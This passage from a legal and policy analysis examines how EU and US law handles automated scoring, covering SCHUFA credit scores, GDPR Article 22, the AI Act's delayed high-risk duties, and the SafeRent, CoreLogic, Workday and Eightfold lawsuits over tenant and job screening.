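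The procedure can be slow, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for as long as CK did. More than five years passed between the Austrian judgment in CK's favour and the CJEU's ruling, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

### Courts and authorities after the rulings

OQ's case also returned to the national court in Wiesbaden. In November 2025, more than seven years after she complained to the commissioner, the court held that SCHUFA had to explain in detail how it had arrived at her score.

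Other people sued SCHUFA for damages in Germany's civil courts, which disagreed about whether the score was decisive. SCHUFA argues that lenders also consider other information, such as income. Some courts dismissed claims because the claimant could not show that a particular company had relied heavily on the score. In spring 2025 the regional courts in Bamberg and Bayreuth ordered SCHUFA to pay damages.

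The bank's files would settle whether it draws strongly on the score, because they show how many people with similar scores it accepted. A data protection authority can demand those figures, so it is better placed than an individual to prove that the bank does.

In 2025 the Austrian data protection authority issued a ban concerning the automated scores of KSV1870, one of the country's main credit agencies. An order to stop a practice can protect people who never complained, whereas damages go only to those who sue.

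In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company whose software had rejected credit card applications from several customers despite their good credit standing. When the customers asked why, the company did not explain properly. The case was much simpler than OQ's because there was no question which company had made the decisions.

In 2024 the German government tried to repair the legal basis for scoring by proposing to replace Section 31 with a new section that would have restricted the data agencies could use. The bill lapsed when early elections ended the parliamentary term.

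In 2026 SCHUFA introduced a simplified score between 100 and 999 points, based on 12 criteria. These include missed payments, the age of a person's oldest bank account and the number of loans they have recently taken out. People can look up how many points they received for each criterion. US lenders used similar scorecards in the 1970s, and they are far easier to explain than a percentage from an undisclosed formula.

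Applicants still can't tell from the points what a particular bank requires. Someone with 640 points can see that recent loans lowered the total, but not whether the bank required 650 or 750, or whether it also used its own information. A clearer score may strengthen the case that Article 22 applies, if lenders trust it enough to follow it automatically.

### What a refused applicant can do

An applicant in the EU can now send questions to both the lender and the agency. Each generally has one month to reply, free of charge, and can take two more months for complicated requests. The lender should say whether it used a solely automated process and, if so, explain its logic. If the lender relies heavily on a score bought from the agency, the agency must explain how it produced that score from the applicant's data. Anyone who finds an error can demand a correction.

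Unlike US law, the GDPR does not require lenders to send applicants the reasons for a refusal or offer to provide them, so applicants get no explanation unless they think to ask. Organisations that make solely automated decisions must say so in their privacy information, but an applicant may not notice a paragraph in a long document.

Human review at SCHUFA also has limited value, because an employee there can correct a record and produce a new score, but only the bank can grant the loan. The bank might reconsider or ask the applicant to start again.

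A newer EU law fills some of these gaps for consumer credit. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to tell rejected applicants if they used automated processing and how to contest the result. Applicants can ask for an explanation and a human review whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if a person made the final decision, so they don't have to prove that the lender drew strongly on a score. The directive doesn't cover job applications, rentals or public benefits.

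### The AI Act's duties and their delay

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems themselves, including those that only assist a human decision-maker. Its high-risk category covers most software that filters job applications, evaluates people's creditworthiness, assesses claims for public benefits or helps officials examine visa applications. The Act does not specifically list tenant screening, but a system that evaluates a tenant's creditworthiness may qualify.

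Vendors of high-risk systems must assess and reduce risks, check their training data for bias, document how the system works, and design it to keep automatic logs and allow human oversight. Decision-makers must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent staff to supervise the system, and monitor how it performs. Public bodies, and lenders that use AI to assess creditworthiness, must also examine how the system is likely to affect people's fundamental rights before first using it.

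These duties could help applicants who never complain, because the vendor has to look for problems before selling the product. But vendors of most of these systems assess their own compliance. Outside authorities can inspect the documents, though the Act doesn't require an independent bias audit of every hiring or credit model.

Article 26(11) also requires decision-makers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 lets people who believe such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions based on a system's output even if an official took part, so it applies to cases that Article 22 misses. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The decision-maker must provide the explanation,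 so the difficulty of explaining another company's score may return.

High-risk systems were due to come under these rules in August 2026. On 7 May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on an amendment setting new dates, including one for the notice right in Article 26(11), according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, gave the amendment its final approval in June.

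The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers hiring, credit, benefits and visas, and the later one covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. Until December 2027, a refused applicant cannot effectively use Article 86 and must rely on the GDPR or sector-specific rules.

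### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed changing Article 22 itself, in a separate bill on data rules. The bill would turn the right not to face solely automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also state that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The employer with 60 applications could then use software to reject applicants, who could still ask for human review afterwards.

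The argument for the change is that the present wording is unclear. A company with enough staff could have a person make almost any decision, so under a strict reading of "necessary" the contract exception covers very little. An online lender that promises an answer in minutes cannot easily tell whether it is breaking the law. According to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the Commission has said its bill is not meant to weaken protections.

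European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, thinks the proposal does exactly that. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. A strict rule makes the company justify automation before it rejects anyone, while the Commission's version relies more on applicants to know about their right to human review and use it. Trade unions object more broadly. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the bill would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment before proposing the bill.

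Member states pulled back from part of the plan. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's June draft again describes a right not to face solely automated decisions. On contracts, however, its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles of an EU law, still accept that a company may automate a decision that a human could take. They add that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

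Recitals guide judges but do not bind them as articles do, so a court could still interpret "necessary" strictly. Supporters of reform dislike this reliance on recitals. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) complains that the Council has cut back changes to the GDPR's articles while expanding the recitals. He argues that this gives more power to the regulators whose strict interpretations made reform necessary. His criticism concerns the whole bill, but it also fits the treatment of automated decisions.

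Another part of the June draft could affect applicants just as much, because they use the GDPR's right of access to obtain an explanation. The draft would make it easier for organisations to reject access requests as abusive, for instance when someone hopes to provoke a refusal and then demand compensation, and would lower the burden of proof for showing abuse. An applicant who wants an explanation in order to contest a rejected application is using the right as intended, but may have to convince a company that suspects otherwise.

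The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that tracks them. Negotiations between the Council and the Parliament can begin only after the Parliament has agreed its position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In the meantime, Article 22 remains in force as the CJEU interpreted it. The Commission's proposal would not redefine "decision", so even if it passed, a credit agency whose score largely settles a loan application would still have to explain that score.

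## SafeRent and the scoring of tenants with housing vouchers

In 2021, Mary Louis, a tenant in Massachusetts, was refused a flat because of her tenant-screening score. Unlike OQ in Germany, she had no right to an explanation of it. She and another applicant sued the vendor, SafeRent Solutions, in one of the first US cases on whether a company that scores tenants is liable when landlords turn them away.

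### The refusal

Louis applied for a flat in Malden, near Boston. She held a housing choice voucher, a federal subsidy for people on low incomes. The local housing authority pays part of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. On 27 May 2021 the property manager, Metropolitan Management Group, emailed her that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy because her SafeRent Score was too low. Metropolitan told her to call the screening company with any questions.

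Louis sent references from two landlords showing that she had paid her rent on time or early for 16 years, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening. She had already given notice on her old home. The flat she found cost $200 more a month and was in an area with more crime.

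The other applicant, Monica Douglas, also had a voucher and failed the same company's screening at a different landlord's building. The landlord cited her credit history and a housing court record from an eviction that began when a previous landlord wanted her flat for a relative. A local housing group helped her appeal, and the new landlord accepted her. SafeRent's software allowed human review in both cases, but only Douglas's landlord was willing to do it.

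### What the score left out

Louis, Douglas and a Somerville charity that helps tenants described the scoring in their *Amended Complaint* (2022), relying partly on SafeRent's marketing. SafeRent scored each applicant from 200 to 800. It considered credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and evictions, but did not disclose how much each factor counted. Debts unrelated to rent could therefore lower the score.

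Each landlord set its score cutoffs with SafeRent's advice. A landlord might accept applicants with 500 points or more, ask for a larger deposit from those with 450 to 499, and reject the rest. Landlords could not change the factors in the score or their weights, and according to the plaintiffs they received the result without the records behind it. One landlord's staff wrote of rejected applicants, "We do not know why they were denied."

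SafeRent's score also did not account for the voucher. In Massachusetts in 2021, housing authorities paid landlords an average of $1,159 a month for each voucher holder, and tenants spent $423 on rent and utilities, so the authorities covered at least 73% of the total. At a 73% share, a tenant with a $2,000 rent would pay $540. Suppose two applicants have the same debts and the same 10% chance of missing three months' payments, but only one has a voucher. The landlord's expected loss would be $162 for the applicant with the voucher and $600 for the other.

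| | No voucher | Voucher covering 73% |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's monthly share | $2,000 | $540 |
| Landlord's loss if the tenant misses three months | $6,000 | $1,620 |
| Average loss at a 10% risk | $600 | $162 |

The voucher holder would need a 37% chance of missing those payments to cost the landlord as much on average as the other applicant. A score that treats the two applicants alike therefore greatly overstates how much rent the landlord risks losing with the voucher holder.

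The voucher also makes missed payments less likely. Tenants generally pay 30% of their adjusted income, so a share of $540 corresponds to an income of $1,800 a month. If that income falls to $1,000, the tenant's share drops to $300 and the housing authority pays the remaining $1,700. Past debts are weak evidence of how someone will cope with a payment that shrinks when their income does.

Landlords still have some reason to check voucher holders, who can miss their share of the rent or damage a flat. The dispute was over whether credit debt helps predict which tenants will do so. Credit scores estimate the risk that a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt, and they do not include income. The plaintiffs cited a 2019 Federal Reserve survey of people who expected to leave a bill unpaid, in which 45% expected to miss a credit card bill and 23% their rent or mortgage. This suggests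 that many people put housing first, but it doesn't show whether people with card debts miss rent more often than people without them, which is what a landlord needs to know.

Credit scores also differ by race. In October 2021 the median was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. The plaintiffs argued that a tenant score built largely on credit history would therefore lead landlords to reject Black and Hispanic applicants more often.

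### SafeRent's defence and the 2023 ruling

SafeRent asked the federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the case. It argued mainly that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because it was not a landlord and made no housing decisions. SCHUFA had defended itself in much the same way, by pointing to the banks that bought its scores.

Judge Angel Kelley rejected the argument in July 2023. The Act forbids landlords to refuse someone a home because of race, and it forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home for that reason. Kelley (2023) explained in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* that this wording concerns the consequences of an action, whoever takes it. The plaintiffs had plausibly claimed that SafeRent effectively controlled the decision, because it alone determined the scores and landlords relied on them.

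SafeRent and Metropolitan also objected that the plaintiffs had no figures on who was actually refused, only evidence that credit scores differ by race across the whole population, and that credit was just one part of the formula. Kelley found it enough at that stage that a policy relying on credit history would predictably reject more people from groups with weaker credit. She would not penalise the plaintiffs for failing to state the weight of each factor, since SafeRent kept the weights secret. This matters for other applicants because they can rarely obtain a vendor's data before a lawsuit begins.

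The Fair Housing Act does not list voucher holders as a protected group, so the federal claim covered only Black and Hispanic applicants. The claim on behalf of voucher holders of every race depended on Massachusetts law, which forbids discrimination based on a tenant's source of income. Kelley let both claims proceed but dismissed a claim under the state's consumer protection law because the plaintiffs had not alleged conduct bad enough to count as unfair.

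### The settlement

SafeRent settled in March 2024, and Kelley gave final approval on 20 November. The company agreed to pay up to $2.275 million. The plaintiffs' lawyers received $1.1 million, and the remaining $1.175 million had to cover administrative costs, $10,000 each for Louis and Douglas, and payments to other tenants (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*).

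The settlement payments were for voucher holders who were denied a home in Massachusetts because of their SafeRent score, going back to May 2021, or to May 2020 for Black and Hispanic applicants. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) required SafeRent to supply contact details for everyone its software had recommended refusing or accepting with conditions. The settlement could therefore reach people who never knew why a landlord had turned them down, although they still had to submit a claim form.

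The agreement also changes SafeRent's practices for five years, starting no later than March 2025. For its "affordable" housing model, the company may no longer provide a score or a recommendation to accept or decline. Landlords who use its other models receive a score only if they certify that the applicant does not have a voucher. SafeRent can bring back a score for voucher holders only if the National Fair Housing Alliance (a civil rights group) or another agreed organisation finds it valid for them. The payments are limited to Massachusetts, but a news report republished by Cohen Milstein, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, describes the ban on scores as nationwide.

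Landlords still receive the applicant's underlying records, and SafeRent may pass on an ordinary credit score from another company. SafeRent does not have to investigate whether a landlord's certification is true. A landlord could therefore refuse a voucher holder because of the same debts, but a staff member would now have to look at them and decide. The agreement does not require the landlord to hear an appeal.

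SafeRent denied wrongdoing and said that it settled because litigation is slow and expensive. Nobody proved in court that the score was a poor predictor of missed rent, that it rejected more Black and Hispanic applicants, or that it caused Louis's refusal. In her 2023 ruling, Kelley had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true. When she approved the settlement in the *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024), she found the relief adequate given the costs and risks of trial. The agreement does not bind other vendors, and other judges do not have to follow the 2023 ruling.

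### The CoreLogic case

A similar case did go to trial. It concerned CrimSAFE, a criminal-record search for rental applicants that SafeRent sold when it was called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. Carmen Arroyo wanted to move to a larger flat in her building in Connecticut so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a severe brain injury, could live with her. In April 2016 the property manager, WinnResidential, refused to let him move in because CrimSAFE had found a criminal record. The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which was later withdrawn.

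Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy group, argued that CrimSAFE had a disparate impact on Hispanic and Black applicants. After a ten-day trial, Bryant (2023) ruled for CoreLogic on the housing claims in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*. Six days later, Kelley let the SafeRent case proceed.

On 20 February 2026 the federal appeals court for Connecticut, New York and Vermont upheld that result but changed the reasoning (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026)). The judges agreed with the plaintiffs that the Fair Housing Act exempts no type of company, so a screening vendor can be liable. But a plaintiff must show that the vendor's conduct directly caused the refusal, not just that the vendor could foresee it.

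Arroyo failed this test because WinnResidential had made the important choices. It chose which offences mattered and how far back to search, and it hid the details from its on-site staff, who saw only that a record existed. Each report included an instruction for the landlord to check that the records were relevant. WinnResidential had said it did not know the facts behind its refusals because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports, but the judges still treated the decision as its own. Arroyo also argued that CoreLogic could have left out charges that had not led to conviction. The judges replied that federal law allows companies to report such charges for seven years.

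The two products gave landlords different amounts of control.

| | SafeRent Score, as the plaintiffs described it | CrimSAFE, as the trial court found |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided what counted | SafeRent chose and weighted the factors | The landlord chose the offences and the period |
| What the landlord could see | The result | The full record, unless it restricted access |
| What the landlord still decided | The pass mark | Every later step, including the refusal |
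| Outcome | Settlement | Judgment for the vendor |

SafeRent would have been easier to hold liable under the appeals court's test, because its customers could neither inspect nor change the formula. It could have replied that landlords set the pass mark and were free to make exceptions, as Douglas's landlord did. Massachusetts belongs to a different appeals circuit, so the 2026 decision would not have bound Kelley. (Job applicants are now testing similar claims against hiring vendors.)

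The appeals court also held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center could not sue on its own behalf, because an organisation cannot create an injury by spending money to oppose a company. Kelley had allowed the Somerville charity to sue in 2023, but the Supreme Court tightened the rule in 2024. Advocacy groups will find it harder to bring cases without an affected tenant.

### Errors and disputes

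Tenant-screening companies rely heavily on court records, which are often unclear or wrong. Princeton University researchers examined 3.6 million eviction records from 12 states and reported in 2021 that, on average, 22% were ambiguous about how the case ended or misrepresented the tenant's history. That figure describes the court data, so it doesn't show how many screening reports contain mistakes. In 2023 the credit agency TransUnion agreed to pay $15 million after federal regulators alleged, among other things, that its rental screening business had failed to ensure that eviction records were accurate.

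Screening companies do not have to publish how often applicants dispute their reports. Reports could be inaccurate even if few applicants disputed them, because applicants may never see theirs. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives tenants the same right as borrowers to dispute errors, but a landlord need not hold the flat while the company investigates.

Arroyo spent months trying to see her son's file. CoreLogic first told her to provide a power of attorney, which her son was too badly injured to grant. It later offered to accept the court certificate making her his conservator, but her copies did not show the required seal. She learned about the shoplifting charge from WinnResidential in December 2016, and Mikhail moved in the following June, 14 months after the refusal. Bryant awarded him $4,000 for the period when CoreLogic had demanded the power of attorney he could not grant. The appeals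 court reversed the award because Arroyo had not sent a valid certificate even after CoreLogic explained what it needed.

The right to correct mistakes would not have helped Louis if her debts were recorded accurately. She complained that those debts were a poor guide to whether she would pay her rent, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not let applicants dispute which factors a score uses.

### Federal guidance and state laws

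In spring 2024 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) published guidance on how the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant screening, including algorithmic screening. It advised landlords and vendors to use only relevant records and to let applicants challenge negative information. HUD withdrew the guidance in 2025, the year federal agencies began to retreat from disparate impact in lending.

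In January 2026 HUD proposed deleting its regulation on disparate impact, though the appeals court still applied it in the CoreLogic case a month later. If the regulation is deleted, tenants could still bring disparate impact claims, because those claims rest on the Fair Housing Act itself. Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review a mortgage case in which the petitioner argued that lower courts had made these claims too easy to bring. Declining a case does not mean that the justices agreed with the lower court.

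Since January 2024, California landlords who want to use the credit history of an applicant with a government rent subsidy must let the applicant offer other evidence that they can pay their own share of the rent. Under this rule, Louis, whose voucher covered about 69% of her rent, would have needed to show only that she could afford the remaining 31%.

Since May 2025, Massachusetts tenants have been able to ask a court to seal some eviction records, including many from cases in which the tenant was not at fault. Douglas's record might qualify, but she would have to know about the law and apply. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. They cover housing and give tenants a state-law basis for a claim even if HUD deletes its own regulation.

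## The lawsuits against Workday and Eightfold over job screening

Two lawsuits against job-screening vendors in the federal court for northern California raise questions similar to those in the SafeRent case, which settled before trial. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in February 2023, rejected applicants claim that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age, sex and disability. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which began in January 2026, applicants claim that Eightfold compiled reports about them that they could neither see nor correct.

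### The two complaints

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that take applications through Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. Another company rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

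Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. He says that its tools learn from biased data, and that some employers also use Workday-branded personality tests on which people with depression are likely to do worse. Three other named plaintiffs have since joined him.

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, whose customers include Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). They say the company collects information about people from social media profiles and other online sources, and gives employers a match score between 0 and 5 for each applicant. It also allegedly labels applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert" before anyone reads their applications, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). "They're not giving me any feedback,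 so I can't address the issue," Kistler told the New York Times in an interview quoted in LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for "Gatekeeping" Resumes* (2026).

Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, which Kistler and Bhaumik's lawyers filed, relies on that act and two California laws, one on investigative reports about individuals and one on unfair competition. It makes no discrimination claim.

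### The vendor as the employer's agent

Federal law forbids employers to discriminate in hiring, and defines "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Workday argued that this definition did not cover a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it gave too few facts, but in July she allowed the main part of a fuller version to proceed.

Lin reasoned that an employer cannot escape the law by handing a traditional hiring task to someone else. A company that takes over rejecting applicants becomes the employer's agent and must obey the same rules, whether it uses people or software. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet, which plays no part in the choice when an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and drops everyone over 40. Mobley had plausibly claimed that Workday did play a part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting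 others. The rejection at 1:50 a.m. supported his claim because it suggested that no person had read his application.

At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer to consider a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, then sells it to employers who don't know this. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable unless the law also covered the vendor.

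The judge dismissed two other claims. She found that Workday was not an employment agency because it did not find workers for employers. She also found that Mobley had not shown that Workday meant to discriminate, since knowing about a tool's unequal effects is not the same as intending them. That left the disparate impact claim, which does not require intent.

The agent theory is weakest on control. An agent normally acts under the direction of whoever appoints it, but an employer can't see or direct how a vendor's model weighs a CV. In *Algorithm as Agent*, a law review essay defending Lin's approach, Chang (2026) answers that the right to control matters more than its use. Employers can switch features off, change their settings, override a result or cancel the contract. But the more closely employers control a tool, the more it looks like a spreadsheet than an agent. The plaintiffs have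 to show that employers keep enough control to make Workday their agent, and that Workday's software still influences who passes the screening.

Under Chang's test, a vendor whose software only recommends applicants is an agent if recruiters almost never override its recommendations, even though a recruiter formally decides. The CJEU used a similar idea when it asked whether banks "draw strongly" on SCHUFA's scores.

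The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has not ruled on the theory. Workday relies on the court's 1993 ruling that individual supervisors are not liable as their employer's agents. Lin replied that the judges in that case wanted to protect individuals with limited resources, which does not describe Workday.

### The age collective

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other people to join his age discrimination claim in a collective action. People must sign up to join a collective, whereas they usually belong to a class action unless they opt out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI "denied" a recommendation.

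Workday replied that nobody fitted this description because it does not recommend applicants. Lin pointed to the company's own account of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares the skills in a CV with those in a job advertisement and grades the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A "low" grade could count as a denied recommendation even if a person then rejected the applicant. She left the two sides to settle whether "fair" would count too.

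Lin also explained what harm an applicant must show. Someone who wants a court to stop a discriminatory practice must show that it made them compete on unequal terms and that they intend to apply again, but not that they would have got the job. An applicant who wants money may have to show that they were qualified. This distinction helps rejected applicants, who rarely know how they compared with the person hired.

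The ruling came early in the case and applied a low standard of proof. Lin had to decide only whether the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that the applicants' situations were similar enough to justify telling them about the case. Workday can ask her to reverse the decision now that both sides have exchanged evidence.

Finding the people to notify was another problem. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, and that an invitation might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, was no reason to leave applicants uninformed. She noted that Workday can see which customers have turned on its AI features, and that its contracts let it open applicants' records under a court order. Graduation dates could roughly indicate age. A vendor's records can therefore identify applicants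 who never knew that software had graded them.

In July 2025 Lin added people ranked by the tools of HiredScore, a company that Workday had bought the year before. That December she approved a plan for notifying applicants, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to a press release republished by the radio station KCCR, and more than 15,000 did.

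### Whether age law protects applicants

Workday then argued that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets existing employees, but not applicants, sue over disparate impact. The act forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in ways that harm "any individual" because of age. Federal appeals courts covering the Midwest and the Southeast have held that "his employees" excludes applicants. Workday also argued that Congress had considered adding applicants to this part of the act but never did so.

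The plaintiffs' side stresses the words "any individual". AARP, which represents older Americans, argued that these words include applicants, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. Another judge in Lin's court accepted this reading in 2017 in a case against the accounting firm PwC, which later settled for nearly $12 million.

Workday argued that the 2017 decision had deferred to the EEOC's view that the act covers applicants. Judges no longer have to defer to agencies in this way since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* ruling. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026 because the earlier judge had not relied on such deference. Judges may also still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, as Bussing points out in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Lin later refused to let Workday take the question straight to the Ninth Circuit,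 according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Workday can still appeal at the end of the case, and a ruling in its favor could undo the whole collective. That would hurt older applicants in states such as Illinois and Florida, where federal courts must follow the narrower reading, because the nationwide collective lets them bring a claim they could not bring at home. The race and sex claims are not at risk because the law behind them explicitly covers applicants.

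### California law

The plaintiffs also rely on California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, although some of them live outside California. Lin dismissed these claims in March 2026 because nothing in the complaint connected them to the state. The plaintiffs then alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and on 22 June she let the claims proceed. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she reasoned that a state regulating conduct inside its borders is not applying its law outside them, wherever the rejected applicant lives.

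Workday had argued that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. Lin disagreed, following a 2023 ruling by the California Supreme Court that a business acting for an employer is liable for its own conduct. Lin's decision matters because Mobley has not accused any particular employer of discrimination. At the hearing a week earlier, Lin had said that Workday's position would perversely expose it to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world", Law360 reported.

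California has also written the agent theory into its rules. Since October 2025, its definition of an employer's agent has included anyone who performs a traditional hiring function for the employer, even if an automated system does some or all of the work. These rules do not depend on the EEOC, whose guidelines on disparate impact the federal government is trying to repeal.

In June, Lin also allowed a claim that Workday's tools may infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She had dismissed an earlier version, which did not explain how software could detect one applicant's cancer and asthma. That month she also struck out a race claim by an Asian American plaintiff and a theory based on how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add them.

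### Workday's defence and what remains unproved

The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants as well as the age collective. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the collective (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions at issue. It says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine, job by job, who controlled the decision.

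Workday also says the plaintiffs treat three different products as one. Candidate Skills Match grades a CV against a job advertisement, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a position, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider. Two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and each customer chooses whether to turn them on.

Workday's most damaging arguments are about gaps in the plaintiffs' evidence. It says nothing shows that its AI ever scored the great majority of the 15,000 people in the collective. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the plaintiffs' data does not include it, and gave no opinion on whether the tools caused the rejections. Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes for the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as for nearly 500 that had not.

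Workday should win if the tools made no difference to who was rejected, but the comparison of employers does not establish this. It relies on the accounts of people who mostly remember being refused or hearing nothing, which happens to almost everyone who applies for hundreds of jobs. A better test would compare the grades of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications for the same position, then check how often recruiters interviewed people with low grades. The plaintiffs would need applicants' ages or graduation dates to do this.

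Mobley's record of rejections was enough to start the case but would prove much less at a trial. Suppose that 5% of applicants pass the first screening for a typical job and that each result is independent. An ordinary applicant would then have a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of failing 100 times in a row. If only 2% pass, the chance is 13%. Many of the millions of people who apply through Workday would have a record like his by chance alone.

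No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate, or that they scored any of the named plaintiffs. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to pursue their claims individually, which few could afford.

### One vendor and many employers

A vendor with many customers can shut the same person out of many jobs. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they judge independently, about one in 1,000 people who apply to all ten will be rejected by every employer (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%). If all ten use the same score and pass mark, half will be rejected by every employer, because anyone who fails at one fails at all of them.

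Most real cases fall in between. The table shows what happens when some of the ten employers share a score and the others judge independently.

| Employers sharing the score | Chance that all ten reject an applicant |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1.6% |
| 9 | 25% |
| 10 | 50% |

The risk grows slowly at first and then very quickly, because even a few independent employers give most people another chance. Each employer rejects half of its applicants in every row, so an audit of one employer's selection rates would look the same whether the employers rejected the same people or different ones.

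Bommasani and colleagues found that pymetrics's rejections overlapped in this way. Mobley's 2024 complaint says that Workday's tools integrate pymetrics. Workday replied that the integration feature only connects employers to other companies' tests, and its November filing does not list that feature among the three in dispute. The study shows that a shared vendor can repeat its rejections, but it isn't evidence that Workday's current tools do so.

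Candidate Skills Match probably repeats mistakes across employers less than a fixed personality score would, because it compares each CV with a particular advertisement. The same person could be a "strong" match for one job and a "low" match for another. But if the software failed to recognise an outdated name for a skill, for instance, older applicants might receive lower grades from every employer that had turned it on.

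Kleinberg and Raghavan showed mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that employers who all use the same algorithm can end up with worse hires overall, even if it is more accurate than any one employer's own judgement. When employers judge separately, one can hire a good applicant whom another has missed.

The number of employers also affects what an applicant can prove. An applicant who sues one employer usually has only one rejection, which is weak evidence of discrimination. By suing the vendor, Mobley could present more than 100 rejections together. Lin called Workday their "common denominator" and compared his record to that of 100 similar, qualified people who had all failed to get a job with one employer. Workday argues that each job needs to be examined separately, which would split up that evidence again.

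### Whether a match score is a consumer report

The Eightfold plaintiffs avoid these problems of proof by treating the score as a "consumer report", as ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) explains. If a court agrees, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives applicants much the same rights over a match score that borrowers have over a credit report. The Act is also stricter with employers than with lenders, because employers must get an applicant's written permission before they buy a report and give the applicant a copy before they refuse a job because of it.

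Three conditions matter most. The report must concern someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or similar matters. Somebody must use it, or expect to use it, to decide on a job, a loan or another listed purpose. And it must come from a consumer reporting agency, a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others.

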